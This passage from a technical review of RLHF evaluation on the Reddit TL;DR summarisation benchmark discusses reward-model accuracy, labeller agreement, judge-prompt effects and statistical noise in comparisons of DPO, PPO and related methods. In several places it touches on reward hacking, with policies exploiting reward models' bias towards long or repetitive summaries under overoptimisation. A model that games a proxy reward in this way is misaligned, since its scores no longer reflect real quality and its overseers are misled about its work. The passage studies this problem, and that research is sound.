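Papers now often use TL;DR alongside broader datasets. *InfoPO* (2025), *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) and *Less is More* (2025) combine it with Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 varied prompts with answers scored by GPT-4. *RLTHF* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) pair it with Anthropic's dialogues alone. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) uses TL;DR as a task with no checkable answer, alongside Rust programming problems, where the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests.

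*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls its TL;DR experiment a warmup. The experiment follows the design of an earlier paper but uses Pythia instead of the original PaLM 2 models, which are no longer public. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses Pythia.

| Paper | Year | Policy | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
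| Trivedi and colleagues | 2025 | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40 people |
| *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* | 2026 | Pythia 1.4B | gpt-5-mini |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | 2026 | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4 |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | 2026 | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2026 | Pythia 1B and 6.9B | Skywork reward model, GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemma 3 27B |
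| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | gpt-oss-20b |

Continuing to use Pythia makes sense if the aim is to compare with earlier work. It also lets researchers reuse known settings. For example, Huang, Xia and colleagues train their policy at the same learning rate as the 2024 reproduction.

But sharing a dataset and model is not enough to make two papers' numbers comparable. Huang, Xia and colleagues and *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* both use GPT-4 to compare summaries from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with the reference summaries. Before any preference training, the supervised model wins 42.3% of the time in one paper and 48.5% in the other. Changing the judge can shift results much further. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a win rate for its own method of 60.0%, 78.5% or 43.7%,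 depending on which of three judges scores the same policies. The two judges that scored all five methods ranked them in the same order, so the comparison within the paper is more reliable than any single figure.

The number of test prompts also varies. Banerjee and colleagues use 2,048, which gives a margin of error of about 2 points on a win rate near 50%. *Less is More* uses 400, for a margin of about 5 points. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) draws five sets of 50 prompts. Even if all 250 were different, the margin would be about 6 points, wider than many of the gaps between methods.

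Another problem is that some newer base models can already summarise. Banerjee and colleagues trained three of them on either human comparisons or synthetic ones that language models had written and labelled. Before training, Qwen 2.5 won 41% of its comparisons on TL;DR. Its win rate fell to 20% with 230 human-labelled examples, recovered with about 6,000, and reached 53% with 12,000, still well below what a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data achieved. Human data never caught up with synthetic data for the other two models either. On helpful dialogue, by contrast, human data overtook synthetic data for two of the three models at the largest budget, about $13,000.

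These results depend partly on how they were measured. One language model judged the outputs and another labelled the synthetic data, so the two may share preferences that people do not. The researchers also priced every human label at $1.30, an estimate from a different project. Still, the drop for Qwen does not depend on the price, and suggests that TL;DR's human data can make a capable model worse before making it better.

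### Other narrow testbeds

Most alternatives lack at least one of TL;DR's conveniences. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses both TL;DR and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, but gives no RLHF result for XSum because no human preference dataset exists for it. OpenAI's WebGPT project, which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, released 19,578 comparisons, but the answers are much longer than Reddit summaries and checking them means reading the sources.

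| Testbed | What the model writes | Source of the preferences | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail ratings | Summary of a news article | Paid labellers | Testing transfer from Reddit |
| WebGPT comparisons | Answer with quotations from web pages | Paid labellers | Training reward models on longer answers |
| IMDb sentiment | Rest of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Plotting true reward against KL divergence |
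| XSum factuality | One-sentence news summary | Automatic measures of accuracy | Reducing factual errors |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Next reply in a conversation | Crowdworkers | Testing on broader content |

Researchers still use the news ratings as OpenAI did, to test models trained on the Reddit part of its data. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026), for example, does this with a small judge model.

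Anthropic's dialogues differ from the other datasets because they cover whatever subjects the crowdworkers raised. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* reports 118,000 training comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Developers also use the dialogues to build general assistants. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for post-training an open model, uses 75,815 of the prompts in its final stage, after training on the unfiltered prompts noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding. Instead of the human preferences, it uses a newer reward model's scores of the policy's replies.

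### Preferences in simulated control

Modern preference training began with games and simulated robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on seven Atari games and eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that showed better behaviour. The reward model predicted a reward for every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two clips' total rewards into a predicted choice. The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people labelled clips of its latest behaviour.

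Unlike summarisation, these tasks have a known true reward, such as the score in a game. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it to measure progress. They also used it to produce labels without people, by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 synthetic labels, agents on the robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained directly on the true reward.

Human and synthetic labels sometimes gave different results. In Enduro, a racing game, human labels worked better because people tended to favour any progress towards overtaking other cars, which made the task easier to learn. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. An experiment with synthetic labels may therefore understate or overstate how well a method works with human labels.

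Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made the synthetic labels less perfect in *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated walking and object-handling tasks. Its artificial teachers choose between clips A and B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,[G(A) - G(B)]\big), \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. A large $k$ makes the teacher consistent, and $k = 0$ makes it guess. With $\gamma$ below 1, the teacher gives less weight to the start of a clip. Suppose one ten-step clip earns a reward of 1 at its first step and another earns 0.5 at its last. A consistent teacher with $\gamma = 1$ prefers the first clip. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the early reward counts for only 0.39, and the teacher prefers the second. Other teachers flip a fixed share of their answers, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or call close pairs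 equal. The two algorithms that the researchers tested learned well from a perfect teacher, but often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) do something similar with text in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. They flip random labels in TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogues to see how well versions of DPO perform with noisy labels. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, a summary that people prefer with probability $\eta$ is labeled the winner with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\eta + \varepsilon(1-\eta)$. For the wedding pair, where $\eta$ is 4/7, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers this probability from 57% to 54% and the best-fitting reward gap from 0.29 to 0.17.

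The labels in TL;DR contain disagreement even before anyone flips them, unlike labels from a simulator, and the disagreement is more common on hard pairs than on easy ones. Random flips are equally likely on both, so a method that handles them well may still perform poorly on the disagreement found in human labels.

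## Testing a reward model on one task

PPO and best-of-n rely on the reward model's scores, so researchers usually test the reward model first. The standard test is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which averaged 69% for the largest reward models in the open reproduction of OpenAI's pipeline. How good that is depends on how predictable the labels are.

### How high accuracy can go

In the comparisons behind OpenAI's main results, two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. Suppose that people really do prefer one summary in each pair, and that each labeller picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

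$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$. A perfect reward model would always choose the preferred summary, but its measured accuracy would be about 84% because a single label would match that choice only with probability $p$. A model as accurate as one labeller would score 73%.

The calculation assumes that labellers are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, but the road-trip pair, which split 22 labellers 11 to 11, suggests they aren't. If every pair had the same 84% odds, an even split would turn up about once in 5,000 pairs with 22 votes. That many pairs would need 110,000 votes, and the whole dataset that Gooding and Mansoor used has 64,832. They argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality, with people splitting when the summaries are about equally good.

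For a given rate of agreement, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is lower when some pairs are harder to judge than others. In the extreme case, labellers would all agree on 46% of pairs and guess on the other 54%. Two labellers would then agree 73% of the time, since they would match on half of the guesses. The best possible model would also score 73%, because it could do no better than chance on the guesses. If labellers judge independently, 73% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%.

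Majority votes help estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach in predicting a labeller's choices. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model. Two labellers agreed 69% of the time, while a majority vote of at least three labellers predicted another labeller's choice 74% of the time. The ceiling for these pairs is therefore probably at least 74%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model reached 71%, slightly better than one labeller but worse than the majority vote.

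Labellers may also share mistakes. If they all give too much credit to long summaries, they will agree more often, and a reward model that learns this bias will score higher without judging summaries any better. On the same pairs, the reward model agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, as often as the labellers did. That is reassuring, although the researchers had trained the labellers and may have made the same mistakes.

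Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test, because hard pairs lower the highest accuracy a model can reach. When choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues kept only the more confident validation labels. They set each labeller's confidence threshold where they expected the labeller to agree with them 80% of the time. Accuracy on those labels isn't comparable with accuracy on the full validation split, which also includes the less confident labels.

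Easy pairs may raise a test score without necessarily being the best training data. Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs. One set had high agreement, one had low agreement, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was chosen at random. They tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen pairs. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the low-agreement model was clearly the worst.

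The models had also learned to reward different qualities. Gooding and Mansoor compared their scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with factual consistency and 0.35 with coherence, while the mixed-agreement model's correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Accuracy on one set of pairs would not reveal that difference.

### Scaling and controlled tests

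Keeping the task fixed makes it easier to isolate the effects of data and model size. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining another 5 points from data alone would require about 1.5 million comparisons, and gains would presumably slow as accuracy approached its ceiling.

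Later projects found fairly similar effects of model size on Reddit summaries across model families. In the open reproduction by Huang and colleagues, accuracy rose about 2.2 points per doubling between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of T5, an older family of language models. Accuracy rose from 65.8% at 220 million parameters to 71.4% at 3 billion, or about 1.5 points per doubling. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, however, it rose only about 0.7 points per doubling across the same sizes, so the Reddit figure doesn't carry over to dialogue.

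A narrow task also lets researchers build pairs in which one summary should be preferred. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then had other labellers compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

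The reward model has a bias towards length that doesn't show in that average. When the improving edit made a summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for these edits, 66.0% and 76.2%, and reports 89.2% and 88.6% for edits that made the summary longer. Only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so a 10-point gap on those moves the average by about 2 points. The bias could matter much more in training, where a policy can make every summary longer.

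The reward models made stranger mistakes in other tests. The larger model preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 85% of the time. Another test used summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not usually ask for advice. Adding "What should I do?" should make these summaries worse, but the smaller model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, probably because most of the training posts do ask for advice.

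Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their reward model agreed with labellers on summaries from different sources. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a difference in quality between models could not make the choice easier.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers agree | 6.7B reward model agrees with a labeller | Longer summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
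| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B human-feedback policy | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B model summarising news | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

The reward model agrees with labellers less often on summaries from the human-feedback policy, but labellers also agree with each other less often on them. Much of the reward model's fall in accuracy may therefore come from harder choices, though accuracy alone would make the model look much worse on these summaries. However, the labeller agreement rate has a standard error of 5.9 points, so a moderate decline in the reward model itself would be hard to detect.

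Although the reward model trained only on Reddit, its agreement with labellers on news summaries is within half a percentage point of their agreement with each other. But always choosing the longer news summary matches a labeller 62.4% of the time, only 4 points less than the reward model. The reward model's preferences therefore transfer to news, but it is unclear how much of its success there comes from anything beyond length.

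### Equally accurate reward models can disagree

Two reward models can be equally accurate and still lead to different policies. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 copies of each reward model with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much such copies differ in use. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each pretrained model as a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

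On Reddit summaries, reward models of the same size had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the smallest models and 0.8 for the largest. But they often disagreed about which of several new summaries was best. The table shows how often two of the largest models, with 3 billion parameters each, picked the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Random choice |
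|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

A reward model trained on one task can be underspecified, meaning that the training data allow many solutions that perform equally well on similar data but differently elsewhere. Suppose longer summaries in the training pairs usually cover more of the post. One reward model might learn to reward coverage and another length. They would agree on most held-out pairs and so have similar accuracy.

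Suppose the policy writes 64 summaries of one post, including a long one that repeats itself. The model that rewards length might rank it first, while the other would not. Best-of-n uses only the top of the ranking, where such unusual summaries are most likely to appear. Reinforcement learning goes further by training the policy to write more of whatever the reward model scores highly. The held-out pairs contain few summaries like these, so they can't show which rule a model has learned.

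Different picks would matter little if all the top summaries were equally good, so Eisenstein and colleagues had the other reward models score each model's picks. With 64 summaries to choose from, the 3-billion-parameter models' picks beat a random summary by 2.21 points on their own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 when scored by models from different runs, about a quarter less than on the models' own scores. Some loss is expected from random noise alone. But the scoring models were trained on the same comparisons and may share the faults of the model that made the picks, so the real loss could be larger.

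During reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. Combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The disagreement also appears outside summarisation. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, two models from different pretraining runs picked the same reply out of 16 between 41% and 44% of the time, depending on their size, which is similar to their rate of agreement on Reddit.

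### Accuracy and the trained policy

Accuracy is enough to judge a reward model only if more accurate models produce better policies. Researchers can test a version of this on Reddit summaries with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which uses a log-ratio in place of a score. The log-ratio serves as an implicit reward, so researchers can compute its accuracy on held-out pairs as they would for a separate reward model.

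*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares this accuracy with win rates judged by GPT-4, using Pythia policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy and win rate had little or no correlation for DPO and a variant based on SLiC's loss. They had a weak positive correlation for IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two summaries, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO policies of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relationship with win rate.

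One likely reason is that the accuracy test uses existing summaries, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes. Accuracy may still be useful for a separate reward model, which scores new summaries as the policy writes them.

Two studies examined separate reward models, but neither used a single-task dataset. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on a mixture of general preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies. The 2,733 prompts came from RewardBench, which covers chat, code, mathematics and safety.

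Their outcome measure was regret, the loss from training against a proxy when the gold reward would have been better. They estimated it by the share of the possible gain that a proxy achieves:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\mathrm{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\mathrm{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising one against the proxy and the other against the gold reward, with the same settings. A value of 1 means the two optimised policies earn the same average gold reward.

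More accurate proxies generally did better. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. With best-of-n, accuracy on code prompts correlated at 0.72 with performance on code but only 0.24 with performance on mathematics. A single-task benchmark largely avoids this mismatch because it uses the same kind of prompt for the reward model and the policy. However, matching the prompts helped much less consistently with PPO.

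Wen and colleagues also worked out when accuracy should be enough. Take Gao and colleagues' noise-only case again, with the true reward normally distributed too. If $d$ is the share of any gain in the proxy that is real, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

Accuracy here means agreement with the true ranking, without labelling errors. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in proxy score is also a gain in true score, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% of it is. Some of the reward models departed from this relationship, so their errors were evidently not just random noise. With one gold reward, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger, while with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some that were about as accurate as the proxies for the first.

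Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Suppose the policy writes two summaries of the wedding post. A reward model that scores them 1.00 and 1.01 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 2, provided both give the better summary the higher score. But reinforcement learning depends on how far each score is from the average, so the first model's training signal is a hundred times weaker.

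In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on training time that depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs. If the average variance over the training prompts is $V$, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with other factors held fixed. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. Low variance doesn't hurt best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the outputs, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

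For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used general prompts from UltraFeedback and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. They varied how much of each reward model's training data came from the policy itself. They also compressed the true scores without changing their order, to make a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring the variance.

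| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Model trained half on each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Model trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

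The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore still matters, but in a short run it may matter less than a clear signal.

The table also shows why the source of the test outputs can change the ranking. The model trained only on UltraFeedback outputs is the most accurate of the three learned models on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that such models worked poorly for training policies, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on outputs from the policy being optimised. The findings may differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Flipping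 labels makes a model worse on all kinds of output, whereas changing the source of the training data can make it better on one kind and worse on another.

The best reward model can also depend on the starting policy. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies, none gave the highest true reward for every policy. A reward model that works well for Pythia on Reddit summaries may therefore work less well for Llama, even with the same posts and labels.

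## Comparing training algorithms on one task

Researchers who propose a new training algorithm often test it on a single-task benchmark. They train one policy with the new method and another with an established one, then compare the two win rates. Later work has largely followed the approach of the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. That paper's results give reason to ask whether a ranking of algorithms on one task holds on another.

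### The experiments that introduced DPO

For the film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the first two to eight tokens of a review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set of four. In each pair, they labeled as preferred the continuation that the sentiment classifier rated more positive. These labels contain no noise, unlike the human labels in the Reddit data.

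The researchers made 22 training runs, varying the strength of the penalty. Every 100 steps they measured the KL divergence and the true reward, which here is the classifier's score. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both algorithms optimise the same objective, and that version of PPO was not affected by reward-model errors, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation itself. DPO was the better optimiser in this setup, but the experiment involved no human disagreement.

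On TL;DR, both algorithms started from the same supervised GPT-J model, with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time when both models sampled at temperature 0, always picking the most probable next token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of GPT-J without any summarisation training, while DPO's fell much less. The 4-point gap at temperature 0 is small enough that, if the two win rates came from independent samples, each would need about 1,200 posts for the gap to reach two standard errors.

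The researchers then ran the same policies on news articles. DPO beat the reference summaries only 36% of the time and PPO only 26%, but DPO's lead over PPO was larger than in the previous test.

The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and compared its replies with those people had preferred in the dataset. For PPO they used a publicly available model, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. The paper's only direct evidence that DPO beats PPO on human preferences therefore comes from summaries.

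### How the judge's prompt changed the winner

Rafailov and colleagues also checked GPT-4's judgments against human judgments. They recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries from several policies with PPO's summaries at temperature 0. They had GPT-4 judge the same kinds of comparison with two prompts. In the simple prompt, they asked which summary better covered the post's most important points. In the other, they added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise".

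| Policy compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Supervised model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

PPO narrowly beats DPO with the simple prompt, but the order reverses, again narrowly, with the concise prompt. The researchers added concision to the prompt because GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. One of their examples is a post by a 17-year-old who regrets being ungrateful and wants to do something nice for their parents. Both summaries include the question of what the writer can do to make their parents happy after university, but PPO's repeats it, and a judge that looks only for coverage has little reason to penalise the repetition.

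The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to people's. That is a sensible reason, but the result still depends on the prompt's wording. The DPO comparison used about 150 pairs of summaries, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and neither 47% nor 54% is clearly different from a tie. The volunteers' 58% is stronger evidence because it is two to three standard errors above 50%.

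A judge's win rate can also move closer to people's without the judge agreeing with people more often on individual comparisons. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one. Two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. The concise prompt seems to have corrected an overall bias towards long summaries without making GPT-4 better at predicting which of two summaries a person would choose.

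People preferred the supervised model's summaries to PPO's 43% of the time, while GPT-4 with the better prompt preferred them 32% of the time. Preference training therefore looks like a bigger improvement over supervised training when GPT-4 is the judge than when people are.

### Eight algorithms with nearly the same score

DPO now has many variants, and the papers introducing them often report that the new variant beats earlier ones. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the reported improvement remains when every method gets the same pipeline and careful tuning. It compares eight direct alignment algorithms on TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The study also trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, whose prompts cover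 writing, code, mathematics and general knowledge.

The eight algorithms fall into two groups. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, as in DPO. A pointwise loss treats the two scores separately, raising one and lowering the other whatever the gap between them. Writing $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the two scores, and leaving out scaling constants, DPO and a pointwise method called ASFT use

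$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log\sigma(s_c) - \log\sigma(-s_r)$$

Suppose the chosen summary scores 3 and the rejected one 1. DPO's loss is 0.13, and it stays at 0.13 if both scores drop by 2. ASFT's loss falls from 1.36 to 0.63 with the same drop, although the ranking and the gap haven't changed. (The two methods also compute their scores differently, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found that this mattered much less.)

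In each setting, the researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ for every method, nearly always with several learning rates, and the table shows the best results. The TL;DR column gives the share of 500 posts on which GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to the one in the validation set. The UltraFeedback columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general assistant answers.

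| Method | Loss | TL;DR, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | – | 35.6% | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% |
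| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% |

On TL;DR, pairwise and pointwise methods are mixed throughout the ranking. On UltraFeedback with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one by at least 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score. APO-Zero ranks first on TL;DR and seventh on UltraFeedback with this model, and ORPO does the reverse. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.1, so TL;DR scores would have been almost no help in choosing an algorithm for the larger model on UltraFeedback.

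DPO's 91.2% here is not comparable with the 61% from 2023 because the base model, the judge and the judge's instructions are all different. GPT-4o was instructed to weigh accuracy, completeness, relevance and conciseness, and to ignore length except where it made a summary inefficient. The policies could write up to 256 tokens, and the win rates lack a length correction like the one Stiennon and colleagues applied in 2020.

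Tuning made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. ASFT normally has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta$ to 1. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points, about eight times the gap between the best and worst of the eight tuned methods. The same change raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points. A researcher who compared a tuned new method with ASFT as published could have reported a lead of nearly 50 points on this benchmark.

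### How much of the ranking is noise

With 500 prompts, a win rate $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/500}$. That comes to 1.2 points for APO-Zero's 92.6% and 1.3 points for ORPO's 90.2%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.926 \times 0.074}{500} + \frac{0.902 \times 0.098}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The observed difference of 2.4 points is only 1.4 standard errors, well within the range of chance. So are all the other differences among the top seven methods.

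ASFT scores 87.2%, which is 5.4 points below APO-Zero, and the standard error of that difference is 1.9 points. A gap of 2.8 standard errors would be unlikely to arise by chance if these were the only two methods compared. But it is the widest of the 28 pairwise gaps among eight methods, so the evidence for a real difference is borderline. ASFT also comes last on UltraFeedback with the larger model, which makes a real weakness more plausible.

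These calculations assume that the two methods summarised separate sets of posts. When both summarise the same posts, differences in difficulty between posts affect both methods and cancel out of the comparison. The standard error then depends on how often the methods split, meaning that one wins on a post and the other doesn't. APO-Zero won on 463 posts and ORPO on 451, a difference of 12. If the results were unrelated, the methods would split on about 79 posts, roughly 45 to 33, which gives the standard error of 1.8 points above. If they split on only 36 posts, 24 to 12, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the same difference would reach two standard errors. The number of splits can't be calculated from win rates alone, so papers that compare methods on shared prompts should also report it.

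Scores this close to 100% also make policies hard to compare, because nearly every policy beats the fixed opponent on most prompts, and those prompts provide no information about which policy is better. A direct comparison would be more sensitive. If the Bradley–Terry model applied to whole policies, win rates of 92.6% and 90.2% against the same opponent would correspond to a 58% win rate for APO-Zero against ORPO. On 500 prompts, that would be more than three standard errors from an even split, whereas the difference between the two scores against the common opponent is only 1.4 standard errors. Real preferences won't follow the model exactly, but comparisons through a common opponent generally lose sensitivity as scores approach 100%.

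Evaluating on more prompts also doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In the open reproduction, whether a small PPO policy put spaces between words depended only on the random seed. Judging one such policy on a million posts would have measured that policy precisely but revealed little about PPO. Reporting each method at its best setting also biases the results slightly upward, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

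### Task difficulty or model size?

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain their results by how difficult a task is relative to the model's capacity. Human or synthetic preference data may give all the responses to one prompt higher scores than all the responses to another. This shift doesn't change which response to a given prompt is better. It doesn't affect a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A pointwise loss decreases when the model removes the shift, as in the example where both scores dropped by 2, but removing it uses capacity that could have gone into ranking difficult pairs.

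On their account, this disadvantage appears only at intermediate difficulty. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity for both jobs. If it is very hard, the model cannot do much of either, and the two kinds of loss perform about equally badly. They classify TL;DR as easy and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3-billion-parameter model but intermediate for the larger models.

One test of the idea used a small artificial problem. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1 with two responses of random quality. In one version of the data, both responses to any prompt below 0.5 received an extra 0.9 points. Small neural networks trained with different losses learned to pick the better response, and each experiment was repeated with 1,000 seeds. Without the extra points, all the losses produced equally accurate networks. With them, pairwise losses did clearly better when the network had three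 hidden units. The difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four.

The artificial problem shows that the mechanism can work. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism explains the language models' behavior, because the researchers matched the network sizes to results they already had. They also measured the shift between prompts in the trained language models. As predicted, pairwise training left more of this shift in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed on both tasks.

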